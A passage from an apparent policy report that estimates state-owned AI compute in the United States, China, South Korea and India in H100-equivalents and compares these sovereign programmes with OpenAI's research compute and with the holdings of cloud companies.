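The largest public project is FugakuNEXT, which is due around 2030 and will use Nvidia technology to succeed RIKEN's Fugaku supercomputer. According to News On Japan's *Fugaku NEXT*, RIKEN wants up to 300 times Fugaku's AI performance but only about six times its speed in conventional scientific calculations. Fugaku reached about 2 exaflops on an AI benchmark, so the target would be around 600 exaflops. If that is an 8-bit figure, it equals about 300,000 H100e without sparsity or 150,000 with it. Scientists in drug development, battery research and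 disaster prevention will share the machine with AI developers.

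## The United States, China, South Korea and India

Of the programmes described so far, Humain probably has the most capacity in operation, at no more than 57,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). The US and Chinese governments both have more. US government supercomputers total well over 100,000 H100e. China's three state-controlled telecoms companies reported about as much in mid-2025, not counting the computing centres that Chinese cities have built. South Korea and India direct smaller stocks of chips, most of which are housed by private companies.

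### The American machines already running

National laboratories funded by the US Department of Energy (DOE) have run some of the world's fastest scientific computers for decades. Three of these computers, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, rank second to fourth in the November 2026 TOP500 list, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). The laboratories bought them mainly for simulations, so the machines rarely feature in discussions of sovereign AI, but their chips can also train AI models. The table converts the laboratories' published chip counts and adds the newer AI machines.

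| Machine | Laboratory | Stage in November 2026 | AI chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Argonne, Illinois | Operating | 63,744 Intel Max 1550 | about 53,000 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, California | Operating | about 44,000 AMD MI300A | about 44,000 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Operating | about 38,000 AMD MI250X | 7,000–15,000 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | Operating since November 2026 | about 4,030 AMD MI355X | about 10,000 |
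| Equinox | Argonne | Under construction | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | about 25,000 |
| Solstice | Argonne | Announced | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | about 253,000 |
| Doudna | Berkeley, California | Small early system delivered, full machine due late 2026 | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Not calculable |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos, New Mexico | Announced | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Not calculable |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | Announced, due 2028 | AMD MI430X | Not calculable |

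The four operating machines have between 114,000 and 122,000 H100e, and older and smaller DOE systems would add around 10,000. This is far more than any government in the previous sections runs for its own researchers, but the figure overstates the US advantage. El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons, so outside scientists can't use it. Nearly half of the total comes from Aurora's Intel chips, which few AI developers use and which have less mature software than Nvidia's.

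A machine of this kind can still do serious AI work. Frontier has trained models with a trillion parameters, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). But climate scientists, physicists and engineers also compete for time on Frontier, and DOE would have to displace them to give a large AI project the whole machine for months.

### Lux: half for science, half for sale

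Lux is the first of these machines that DOE ordered mainly for AI. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility operates it for DOE, and AMD pays part of the cost. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which built the servers, also contributed $37 million in kind. It is not clear how the partners divide ownership of the chips, but they have published how they divide computing time.

Half of Lux's 3.5 million server-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission, the federal programme for using AI in science. Each server has eight chips, so the programme gets about 14 million GPU-hours, enough to keep 1,600 chips (about 4,100 H100e) running all year. The other half is for paying customers. AMD will use part of it for development and testing and offer some to partners.

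A paying customer must buy at least 175,000 server-hours (1.4 million GPU-hours) over six months. The facility says this could cover, for example, 40 servers running continuously or 3,200 chips for eighteen days spread over the period. The second option is unusual for a public machine because it lets a customer without a long reservation run one job on most of the system. The arrangement also makes a government laboratory a seller of cloud computing, with its chip supplier as one of the tenants. TechRadar considers this a trade-off to watch as demand from the Genesis Mission grows.

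DOE and AMD announced Lux in October 2025 and planned to deploy it in early 2026. It opened in mid-November, which was still quick for a public supercomputer.

### Solstice and Equinox

The largest American plan is at Argonne, near Chicago. In October 2025, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* described two machines, Equinox with 10,000 Blackwell chips and Solstice with 100,000. Together they would have about 278,000 H100e, more than twice the capacity of the department's four large machines today.

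Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* gives the combined speed of the seven machines as 2,200 exaflops. That is 20 petaflops per chip, four times the dense 8-bit rating of a B200, which suggests a 4-bit figure that also assumes sparsity. If so, treating it as dense 8-bit speed, which gives 1.1 million H100e, would overstate the total. The article's figure of 200 megawatts for Solstice is more useful, because it is close to the 208 megawatts that 100,000 chips need at the 2,080 watts of IT power Epoch AI assigns to a B200.

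Neither machine appears to be in service. Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes both as planned. The table counts Equinox as under construction because DOE said in 2025 that construction would begin immediately and that the machine would arrive in 2026. But in November 2026 Oak Ridge called Lux the first major addition to DOE's computing for the Genesis Mission, which it would hardly have done if Equinox had already opened. Oracle agreed to give DOE access to its existing Nvidia chips in the meantime, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers*.

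DOE's announcement did not make clear who would own the machines. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood noted that it was unclear who was paying for Solstice and where it would be located. He thinks Equinox is a "dedicated region", a section of Oracle's cloud that Oracle installs in a customer's building. If he is right, Oracle would probably own the chips housed at Argonne.

In July 2026, Argonne asked companies and universities to help it build a National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reported that the centre would have about 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia had signed on as its anchor partner. The laboratory, supplier and number of chips all match Solstice, so this is probably the same project renamed or its direct successor, though nobody has confirmed it. The request does not commit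 Argonne to Blackwell, and with 100,000 Vera Rubin chips the centre would have 0.8 to 1.3 million H100e.

Argonne wants private investors to finance most of its planned AI supercomputing centre. According to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026), the laboratory expects to need at least $6 billion of private money in the first eighteen months. By Epoch AI's cost model, 208 megawatts of IT power would cost about $7.9 billion including buildings, so $6 billion is plausible for a first phase. Argonne also asked who would use, co-fund or reserve capacity at the centre, presumably because investors will want their money back.

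No share of Solstice is yet reserved for public science. If Argonne copied the split at Lux, the Genesis Mission would get about 127,000 H100e, roughly as much as DOE's four large machines have today. If investors insisted on more paying customers, the share could be much smaller. A laboratory that spends no federal money on the chips has little to bargain with apart from its land, power supply and staff. But Argonne had Nvidia's commitment before it asked for other partners, which may help it attract investors.

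### How the Genesis Mission uses the machines

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order calls for scientific models trained on federal data and for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Darío Gil, the Department of Energy under secretary in charge of the mission, told a conference in November 2026 that it had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the projects involve more than 70 institutions and have secured $2.5 billion in computing and technology from partners.

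Three projects have time on Lux. One uses AI agents to bring maintenance planning into the design of fusion power plants, another builds models for materials such as 3D-printed alloys, and the third forecasts river flow and temperature weeks to years ahead for power stations in the Tennessee Valley. If Lux's Genesis half were split equally among all 297 projects, each would get about five chips, so the partners' contributions matter more than Lux does. At $1.74 per H100e-hour, $2.5 billion would rent 164,000 H100e for a year. That is a generous upper limit, because part of the sum is technology rather than computing time and companies that donate cloud services tend to value them at list price.

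Some of the scientists the programme is meant to help also criticise it. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) notes that Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research money to Genesis. This matters for compute because private partners can supply chips, but the federal government still has to pay most of the researchers.

DOE's further plans also rely on Nvidia and AMD, but some do not depend on private investors. Mission and Vision, which the US nuclear weapons agency announced for Los Alamos (NNSA, 2026), and Doudna at Berkeley follow the older model in which the government orders a machine from a manufacturer. In 2026 Berkeley Lab installed an early-access system for Doudna with 144 Blackwell chips, or about 360 H100e, so that staff and the supplier, Dell, could practise before the full machine arrived. More than 11,000 researchers use the Berkeley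 centre.

### China: why no single figure exists

China's industry ministry put the country's total "intelligent computing", its term for AI capacity, at 788 exaflops in June 2025. At 16-bit precision, this equals about 800,000 H100e. The total covers every owner, and private companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance hold a large part of it.

An outside estimate gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about one million H100e, to Chinese customers. Because this figure includes both private and public buyers, it is a sensible upper bound for what the Chinese state owned through official channels. It excludes smuggled chips, however. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, while official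 Nvidia sales since 2022 come to only about 400,000 H100e. With smuggled chips, the total for all Chinese customers would be between 1.3 and 2.6 million H100e.

Dividing that total between the state and everyone else is harder, because the government does not own the "national computing network" in the way that AIST owns ABCI. The network began in 2022 as a plan to build data centres in eight hub regions, several of them in the west, where land and electricity are cheap, and to connect them with the crowded east. The state chooses the regions, steers investment towards them and wants common platforms through which customers can rent spare capacity anywhere. A private company can offer its chips on such a platform and still own them.

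Telecoms operators also report capacity that they connect but do not own. In mid-2025, China Telecom claimed 77 exaflops of AI capacity, of which it owned 43. Adding up the claims of every operator and platform would therefore count many chips twice.

### State telecoms companies and city computing centres

The three operators' own capacity is the best-documented part of China's state compute. The state controls all three, although they have listed shares and rent out chips commercially.

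| Operator | AI capacity at end of 2024 (exaflops) | Own AI capacity in mid-2025 (exaflops) | H100e in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 29 | 33 | about 33,000 |
| China Telecom | 35 | 43 | about 43,000 |
| China Unicom | 17 | 30 | about 30,000 |
| Total | 81 | 106 | about 107,000 |

The conversion assumes 16-bit figures throughout. China Mobile states that its figures are in this format, and the other operators' figures make most sense in it. On this assumption, the operators held about 13% of the ministry's national total.

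City governments have also built computing centres, often with Huawei as supplier and a local company as operator. Most of the early ones were small. Wuhan's opened in 2021 with 100 petaflops at 16-bit precision, equivalent to about 100 H100s, and later expanded. A hundred centres of Wuhan's original size would together have only 10,000 H100e. Some newer centres are at least ten times larger, but many are joint ventures in which the city's share of the chips is hard to establish.

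If cities and other public bodies held between 25,000 and 150,000 H100e, the state-owned part of China's compute was roughly 130,000 to 260,000 H100e in mid-2025, a sixth to a third of the national total. The operators' 107,000 H100e is based on published figures, but the range for cities and other public bodies is a guess.

LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, is China's fastest supercomputer and has led the TOP500 since June 2026, with 2.2 exaflops at 64-bit precision. Matching that on paper would take about 33,000 H100s. But the ranking lists only 304-core processors for the machine and no separate AI chips, so its 64-bit speed is a poor guide to how fast it would train a model. It was also the only big Chinese system reported to the ranking, so the list reflects what China discloses more than what it has.

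### Idle chips and domestic chips

Much of China's large stock of AI compute may be unused. Chinese business media claimed in early 2025 that up to 80% of newly built AI capacity was unused, and Reuters reported in July 2025 that many data centres ran at only 20 to 30% of capacity. Local governments and investors had rushed to build after ChatGPT appeared, often without customers. Many centres had only a few hundred chips, too few for a large training run, or were in western provinces, too far from users for services that need quick answers.

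These reports concern different groups of data centres, and the higher figure is hard to verify. Demand for inference has also grown since 2025, so idle capacity has probably fallen. But even at the lower end of the claims, a city's data centre might have done a third of the work that its chip count implied. The government's answer is to sell the surplus capacity through its network. This can fill small centres with small jobs, but it can't combine the centres into one training cluster, for the same reason that dispersal would hamper large runs in the UAE.

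Domestic chips make the H100e count even less reliable. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China by rated speed, mainly because official sales of Nvidia's H20 stopped for a time in 2025. Epoch AI warns that the rating may not reflect real performance. State bodies face stronger pressure than private firms to buy Chinese chips, so the count is probably less reliable for the state's share than for the country as a whole.

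At 0.77 H100e each, 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips count as 77,000 H100e. If immature software and slower memory limited them to 60% of the share of peak speed that Nvidia's chips reach, they would do the work of about 46,000 H100s. Each 910C contains two pieces of silicon, so it can be double-counted in the same way as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its largest standard unit at the end of 2025 linked 384 910Cs, or about 296 H100e, while an Nvidia rack with 72 GB300s provided 182. Huawei's unit needs far more electricity, which is less of a handicap in China than it would be in Europe or Japan.

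### South Korea: 260,000 chips, a fifth of them for the government

Nvidia announced in October 2025 that South Korea would get more than 260,000 of its chips. Four business groups will take about 210,000 of them, although the total is often quoted as if the Korean state had bought them all.

| Buyer | Chips | H100e if all are Blackwell | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government programmes | up to 50,000 | up to 127,000 | Researchers, start-ups, national AI models |
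| Samsung | over 50,000 | about 127,000 | Chip manufacturing, robots |
| SK Group | over 50,000 | about 127,000 | Chip manufacturing, industrial cloud |
| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 | about 127,000 | Self-driving cars, factories, robots |
| Naver | over 60,000 | about 152,000 | Cloud services, industrial AI |

The groups buy these chips with their own money for their own factories and customers. The government helped negotiate the agreement, but this does not make Samsung's chips sovereign compute under the definition used here. Epoch AI notes that governments generally promote the projects Nvidia labels "sovereign AI" while corporations own them, and that these projects made up 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025.

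Even the government's 50,000 chips will be housed mostly in private buildings. The state paid for the first batch of about 13,000 from a 2025 supplementary budget of about 1.46 trillion won ($1 billion). Roughly 10,000 are B200s and 3,000 are H200s, for a total of about 28,600 H100e. The cloud companies NHN Cloud, Kakao and Naver Cloud install and run them. The science ministry allocates more than 10,000 of the chips to universities, research institutes and companies, and the cloud companies can use the rest themselves.

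The government set itself a 2030 deadline for the full number. When Nvidia made the announcement, the government had funded and contracted only the first 13,000 chips of its share, and it planned to buy another 15,000 in 2026. If those arrived on time and were Blackwell chips, the state's programmes would have about 67,000 H100e by the end of that year, somewhat more than Humain. A separate supercomputer planned for the state's science and technology information institute, with 8,496 GH200s, would add about 8,500 H100e.

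The largest later site is the National AI Computing Centre in Haenam, in the south-west. A consortium led by Samsung's IT services company plans to have 15,000 GPUs there in 2028 and 50,000 by 2030. The government first wanted public bodies to own 51% of the centre, but accepted a public stake of under 30% after no company bid on those terms.

The ministry has more influence over who gets to use the chips than over who holds them. In 2025 it chose five teams to develop Korean foundation models, including Naver Cloud, SK Telecom and LG's research institute, and gave them GPUs, data and money. It reviews the teams periodically and drops the weakest so that each remaining team can have more compute. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, among others. This is a sensible alternative to dividing a limited stock of chips among hundreds of applicants.

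### India: directing chips that others own

India's government owns almost none of the compute in its main AI programme. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about 10,400 crore rupees ($1.2 billion) over five years, pays private data centres to rent out their chips cheaply. By late 2025, bidders such as Yotta, E2E Networks, Tata Communications and Jio had offered about 38,000 chips, well above the original goal of 10,000. In February 2026 the minister responsible, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the government would add 20,000 more.

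Most of the chips in the first tender were H100s, so 38,000 H100e is a fair estimate for the first total, though the list also includes older chips, AMD chips and some of Google's TPUs. Vaishnaw said in January 2025 that about 10,000 of the first 18,700 chips offered were ready for use. The providers were to install the rest later, and they could also rent chips to ordinary customers.

The government directs this compute mainly through price. To take part, a provider must match the lowest accepted bid for each type of chip, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill for approved users. These users paid about 65 rupees ($0.75) per GPU-hour on average in 2025, less than half the hourly price under a long-term commercial contract in 2026. Users apply through a government portal, and officials decide who qualifies. Providers pay for the hardware and bear the risk that it becomes obsolete.

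The method also lets the government concentrate capacity. The government selected Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build an Indian language model and gave it 4,096 H100s for six months. That is about 18 million GPU-hours, eighteen times the largest grant to a British start-up from the Sovereign AI Unit and eight times what the final run of the UAE's Falcon 180B needed. In early 2026 Sarvam released a model with 105 billion parameters, trained from scratch. A state can therefore support a large training run without owning a cluster if one of its suppliers has enough chips in one place.

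Because India's government pays for computing time, it has a claim on capacity only while it pays, and the budget would not cover full use for all five years of the mission. If users kept all 38,000 chips busy at 65 rupees an hour, and the subsidy covered 40% of the full price, the subsidy would cost about 1,450 crore rupees a year. The mission set aside about 4,560 crore for compute, enough for roughly three years. In a shortage, a provider with better-paying customers would have little reason to extend the arrangement. The government could then raise the subsidy, write priority clauses into new contracts or use its legal powers over companies, but each would require more spending or damage goodwill.

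India's system also spreads its 38,000 chips among more than a dozen providers, so the largest training run it could support is far smaller than one using all of them.

### The largest state holder

China has the strongest claim of the four on rated speed. Its operators alone had about 107,000 H100e in mid-2025, close to what DOE's four large machines have in November 2026, and their capacity had grown by 30% in six months. At half that pace they would now have about 160,000. Even without further growth, another 15,000 H100e in city computing centres would be enough to match the United States. On these numbers, there is perhaps a three-in-four chance that the Chinese state owns more AI compute than the American government.

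The American total is uncertain mainly because the table leaves out whatever the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies own, and neither publishes a count. The Chinese total is uncertain because the operators report their own figures, nobody outside audits them, and the whole estimate depends on treating listed companies with commercial customers as part of the state. Counting only machines that a government department can assign to its own projects would put the United States first, with much more confidence.

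The United States probably also leads in usable compute. Its chips are in a few large machines that a single job can fill, while China's are spread over many centres, some of them underused and many with Huawei chips that fall short of their ratings. South Korea's and India's programmes are well behind, with about 29,000 H100e contracted in South Korea and 38,000 offered in India.

The ranking could change quickly. Solstice would add 253,000 H100e to the American total if Argonne secures the funding, although private investors would probably own the chips. China relies less on any one project, but its growth depends on how many chips Huawei can make and on whether Beijing lets state companies buy Nvidia's H200, which Washington had approved for export by early 2026.

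## The programmes measured against a lab's research compute

The Chinese and US governments have more AI compute than any other government, but at the end of 2025 OpenAI had several times as much as either for research alone. It then had about 870,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) of research compute, with a range of 630,000 to 1.09 million. Its research used roughly 3.9 billion H100-hours in 2025. Comparing today's state programmes with these numbers understates OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI will probably have two to four times as much research compute by the end of 2026.

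### Nine programmes in one table

Capacities are in H100 equivalents (H100e) for late 2026, except the figures for China (mid-2025) and Japan's subsidised clouds (March 2025).

| State | Operating | Under construction | Announced | Owner and operator | Main users | State can direct | Largest block for one project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 10,000–15,000 | 160,000–230,000, then about 1.8 million | 4 GW more | G42, perhaps Oracle; OpenAI and Oracle operate Stargate UAE | OpenAI | 10,000–38,000 | 2.2 million H100-hours (Falcon 180B, on rented chips) |
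| Saudi Arabia | up to 57,000 | 82,000–114,000 | 470,000–570,000 in Humain's Nvidia and AMD plans | Humain; some tenants bring their own chips | Saudi and foreign companies | up to 57,000 | Not known |
| EU | 35,000–38,000 | 60,000–135,000, partly at tender | at least 600,000 | Public bodies; private consortia for gigafactories | Researchers, small firms | 35,000–38,000 | Not known |
| UK | about 7,700 | None known | about 100,000 | State pays, universities operate | Researchers, start-ups | about 7,700 | up to 1.4 million GPU-hours |
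| Japan | about 21,000 | up to 51,000, partly only announced | 150,000–300,000 | AIST and RIKEN; private clouds | Researchers, companies | about 11,400 | 480 H100s for three months |
| United States | 114,000–122,000 | about 25,000 | about 253,000 | Department of Energy (DOE) laboratories; unclear for newer sites | Scientists, weapons programme | 109,000–117,000 | 3,200 chips for 18 days (on offer) |
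| China | 130,000–260,000 | Not known | Not known | State telecoms companies, cities | Commercial customers, public bodies | 130,000–260,000 on paper | Not known |
| South Korea | up to 28,600 | None known | about 98,000 | Private clouds operate state-funded chips | Researchers, model developers | about 22,000 | Not known |
| India | up to 38,000 | None known | 20,000 more chips | Private data centres | Start-ups, researchers | up to 38,000, while it pays | 4,096 H100s for six months |

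The UAE's lower figure comes from a cloud in Abu Dhabi that Oracle runs for the emirate's Department of Government Enablement. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 185 state-backed projects by the Washington think tank CNAS, lists it as operating with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or about 10,000 H100e. The project's budget is $3.54 billion, about twenty times what the chips would cost, so most of the money must be for other things. The upper figure adds G42's lease in Minneapolis and the "couple of thousand" chips that Khaldoon Al Mubarak mentioned in 2025, some of which may be in the same cloud.

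The table's columns should not be added together. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracked about 2.07 million GPUs in systems built with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips up to July 1, 2026. Just under 5% were deployed, and about 80% were only announced. Humain, South Korea's national programme and Argonne's two machines accounted for up to 970,000, nearly half of the total. State-backed projects are therefore much more prominent among planned machines than among working ones.

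### How the ranking changes

How a state compares with OpenAI depends on whether we count its largest site, the compute it can direct, or its largest grant or offer to one project. The table below divides the first two by OpenAI's 870,000 H100e. It divides the third by the 3.9 billion H100-hours that OpenAI's research used in 2025, because grants last for a limited time.

| State | Largest known site | Site as share of OpenAI's research compute | State-directed compute, same basis | Largest grant or offer, share of a year's research hours |
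|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Stargate UAE, first phase, not yet open | 18–26% | 1–4% | 0.06% |
| United States | Aurora, 53,000 H100e | 6% | 13% | 0.09% |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain's AMD cluster, up to 33,000 | up to 4% | up to 7% | Not known |
| EU | JUPITER, 24,000 | 3% | 4% | Not known |
| Japan | SoftBank's cluster, at least 10,000 | 1% | 1.3% | 0.03% |
| South Korea | Naver Cloud's cluster, about 10,000 | 1% | 2.5% | Not known |
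| UK | Isambard-AI, 5,400 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| India | Sarvam's block, 4,096 | at least 0.5% | up to 4% | 0.5% |
| China | Not known | Not known | 15–30% | Not known |

The UAE leads by a wide margin if whole sites are counted. Stargate UAE's first phase would equal between 15% and 37% of OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025, a range that reflects uncertainty about OpenAI's fleet. But OpenAI will be the main user, so the ratio is a poor measure of the Emirati state's own research capacity.

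China and the United States move to the top when only state-directed compute counts, and the UAE falls to a few per cent. China's share may be too low because the estimate of its compute dates from mid-2025. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily that year and half of it went to research, OpenAI had about 410,000 H100e for research in mid-2025, and the Chinese state had between a third and two-thirds as much. However, much of the Chinese capacity serves the telecoms companies' customers or consists of Huawei chips in scattered centres.

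India made the largest single grant, giving the start-up Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months. That grant provided as many H100-hours as OpenAI's research used, on average, in 40 hours. The UK's maximum grant of 1.4 million GPU-hours equals about three hours of OpenAI's research, and the roughly one million GPU-hours that a Japanese company could get in the first round of the GENIAC programme equals about two and a half hours.

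OpenAI also divides its research compute among many projects, so a comparison with a single project is fairer than these last ratios. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, the final training run of GPT-4.5 took between 86 million and almost 400 million H100-hours. Sarvam's allocation was 4 to 21% as large, and the UK's maximum grant would be at most 1.6% as large.

The public programmes compare better with the leading Chinese start-ups. Z.ai's development budget was enough to rent about 12,000 H100-class chips for a year, a third of the number in the EU's four largest public machines. Japan's three public machines contain nearly as many as Z.ai could have rented. Several governments therefore have enough chips to support one serious model developer, but they divide the computing time among hundreds of projects, many of them outside AI.

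A national project may also rely on a company's chips. In South Korea, a consortium led by SK Telecom trained a model with 519 billion parameters under the government's foundation-model programme. According to CNAS, the main training took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 H200s that SK Telecom had obtained itself, or 1.8 to 2.7 million GPU-hours. The model uses only 33 billion of its parameters at a time, so it needs little computation for its size.

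### Are states the largest holders outside the labs?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the public share of computing power in its dataset fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while the private share rose from less than 40% to about 80%. The paper counts a system as public if a government body or university owns it, and as mixed if public and private owners share it or a private project gets more than 25% of its funding from a government. Companies publish less about their machines than public owners do, so the real shift to private ownership may have been larger.

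Under the same definition, many of today's sovereign programmes would count as mixed, including Japan's subsidised clouds, where the state pays about half the cost. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for private ones. If both rates continued after 2025, the public share would be about 5% in 2028.

The ranking of owners today leaves little room for the claim that states are the largest holders outside the labs.

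| Owner | H100e | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | End of 2025 |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | about 7 million | End of 2025 |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | End of 2025 |
| CoreWeave | 1.1–1.6 million | September 2026 |
| Chinese state | 130,000–260,000 | Mid-2025 |
| US Department of Energy, four large machines | 114,000–122,000 | November 2026 |
| Humain | up to 57,000 | Late 2026 |
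| EU, four large machines | 35,000–38,000 | Late 2026 |
| Mistral AI, one cluster in France | about 35,000 | July 2026 |

According to Epoch AI, hyperscalers clearly rank first and specialised cloud companies probably rank second. CoreWeave (2026), the largest specialised cloud company, reported more than 1.7 gigawatts of active power at the end of September, double the amount at the start of the year. The table assumes the same chip mix as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The lower estimate applies if the 1.7 gigawatts include cooling.

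CoreWeave added more than 200 megawatts in the third quarter. On the same assumptions, that would support 135,000 to 190,000 H100e, more than DOE's four large machines combined. Other specialised clouds, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, may also have more compute than most governments.

The nine states together have at most about 600,000 H100e, even counting older DOE machines and the private chips that Japan subsidises and India rents. That is about 1% of the world's compute in late 2026, and roughly as much as SpaceXAI alone used a year earlier. Chips owned by the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and other countries could raise the total, but they would have to add at least another 500,000 H100e for governments to match CoreWeave.

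Nvidia's "sovereign AI" sales make states' compute holdings look larger, but companies seem to own most of those chips, so the category overlaps with the specialised clouds.

The claim holds only in narrower forms. Among owners of AI chips that don't mainly sell computing or AI services, states are probably the largest. DOE also owns more AI chips than OpenAI or Anthropic, because both labs rent nearly all their compute.

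### One lab's bill against a continent's plan

The EU, national governments and private investors plan to spend about €30 billion ($35 billion) on up to seven gigafactories over several years. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026. The European total would cover about eight months of that spending, and the public contribution of up to €10 billion would cover less than three.

The difference is larger in OpenAI's longer-term plans. OpenAI expects to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to an investor presentation reported by the Financial Times and cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. The European plan is 4% of that. The projection depends on OpenAI's revenue growing almost tenfold, to $350 billion in 2030, and on investors covering a large shortfall until then.

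The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported on December 1 that spending had accelerated sharply in the second half of 2026.

OpenAI pays rent for one year, including electricity and the cloud company's profit, while the consortia would own machines that last for several years. This difference favours Europe. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, $35 billion would build about 0.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly one million H100e with GB300 chips. The tender's minimum is 600,000. At 2026 prices for long contracts, renting that much compute would cost $9 billion to $15 billion a year, or 18 to 30% of OpenAI's 2026 bill. But public users would get only 10 to 34% of the machine time, and the full sites may not open until 2029 or 2030.

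Other budgets are smaller still. The UK's £2 billion for public compute until 2030 equals about 19 days of OpenAI's compute spending in 2026. CNAS found that the ten largest spenders account for roughly 90% of disclosed investment in sovereign AI, and that other spenders' totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars, which OpenAI spends on compute in two or three days.

The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the money in the CNAS index but rank much lower by state-directed compute. CNAS warns that its totals mix early plans, signed contracts and money already spent, so they are a poor guide to installed chips.

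### Differences other than size

Much of the change between rankings comes from how states organise their compute. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) distinguishes governments that buy access from companies, build research networks, invest through funds and state companies, or run AI resources themselves, and notes that one country often does several of these. G42 and Humain are examples of state investment, which can produce enormous sites but gives researchers little right to use them. ABCI and the UK's AI Research Resource are public services, so the state controls nearly all of their compute, though there is much less of it.

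A lab can also reallocate compute faster. In August 2026, OpenAI moved most of the GPUs freed by its restrictions on Astra to other models within a week. A British or European researcher must wait for a call for applications, apply and then compete with unrelated projects. This slows research that depends on trying something, learning from the result and immediately running a larger version. The process takes time partly because public bodies have to justify whom they subsidise, and hundreds of small projects may serve a country better than one language model.

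Public machines have an advantage when commercial demand is high, because their research doesn't compete with paying customers for chips. The share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to research fell in 2025 as it served more customers, whereas a climate model on Frontier, a public supercomputer, isn't affected by such demand. Programmes that need commercial income have less of this protection. Half of the time on Lux is for paying customers, and Humain's largest planned tenants are foreign AI companies.

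Sovereign programmes outside the United States and China also depend on American permission. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. More than three-fifths of all projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partnerships include an American company. A lab in the United States doesn't need an export licence for its next domestic cluster, whereas G42's approval is temporary and Humain still needs licences for its large plans. Of the nine states, only the United States could greatly expand its programme with Nvidia or AMD chips without another government's consent.

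Time may matter most. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year and its power capacity threefold. At those rates, a lab grows nine- to sixteenfold while a state spends two years building a site, and 27- to 64-fold over three years. The EU's gigafactories are an example:

- When the Commission announced them in February 2025, 100,000 H100e was about a third of OpenAI's research compute.
- At the end of 2025, it was 11%.
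- At the end of 2026, it will probably be 3 to 6%, and the tender for the large sites will still be open or only just closed.

Some of this delay is avoidable. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled returns on data centres and concluded that the time needed to connect a site to power matters most, ahead of the energy prices and tax incentives that get more attention from policymakers. Their model concerns commercial investment, but the finding applies even more strongly to a state trying to catch up, because each year spent waiting for a grid connection makes the finished site less valuable relative to a lab's compute.

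### How a state could close the gap

Renting is a state's best option for getting frontier-scale research compute soon, because it avoids the construction delay. At $1.74 per H100e-hour, renting 870,000 H100e, as much as OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025, would cost about $13 billion a year. The €10 billion that the EU and its governments have set aside for gigafactories would cover about ten months. Matching the research compute that OpenAI will probably have at the end of 2026 would cost $27 billion to $53 billion a year, which only the richest governments could sustain.

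SpaceXAI's deal to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic is a precedent for renting out large blocks of compute quickly. A government with enough money could in principle sign a similar contract.

Supply is the main obstacle. CoreWeave had $132.5 billion in committed customer contracts at the end of September, nine years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so a new customer would have to wait for capacity or outbid the labs. Capacity may be getting easier to find, since The Information also reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates in December. But chips rented in Texas remain under American law, so a state that rents them gains scale without the independence that most sovereign programmes promise.

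A state could instead take over capacity that it already hosts. If G42 gave Stargate UAE's first phase to Emirati researchers, the UAE would have up to a quarter of OpenAI's end-2025 research compute in one place, more than any other state could offer one project. The full gigawatt would provide about two million H100e. The contract with OpenAI would probably prevent this as long as OpenAI paid. Afterwards, each new user would need American approval or a place on the exempt list, and G42 would still have to repay its lenders. The Emirati government could probably reserve a tenth of the chips in a future contract more easily than it could seize them all.

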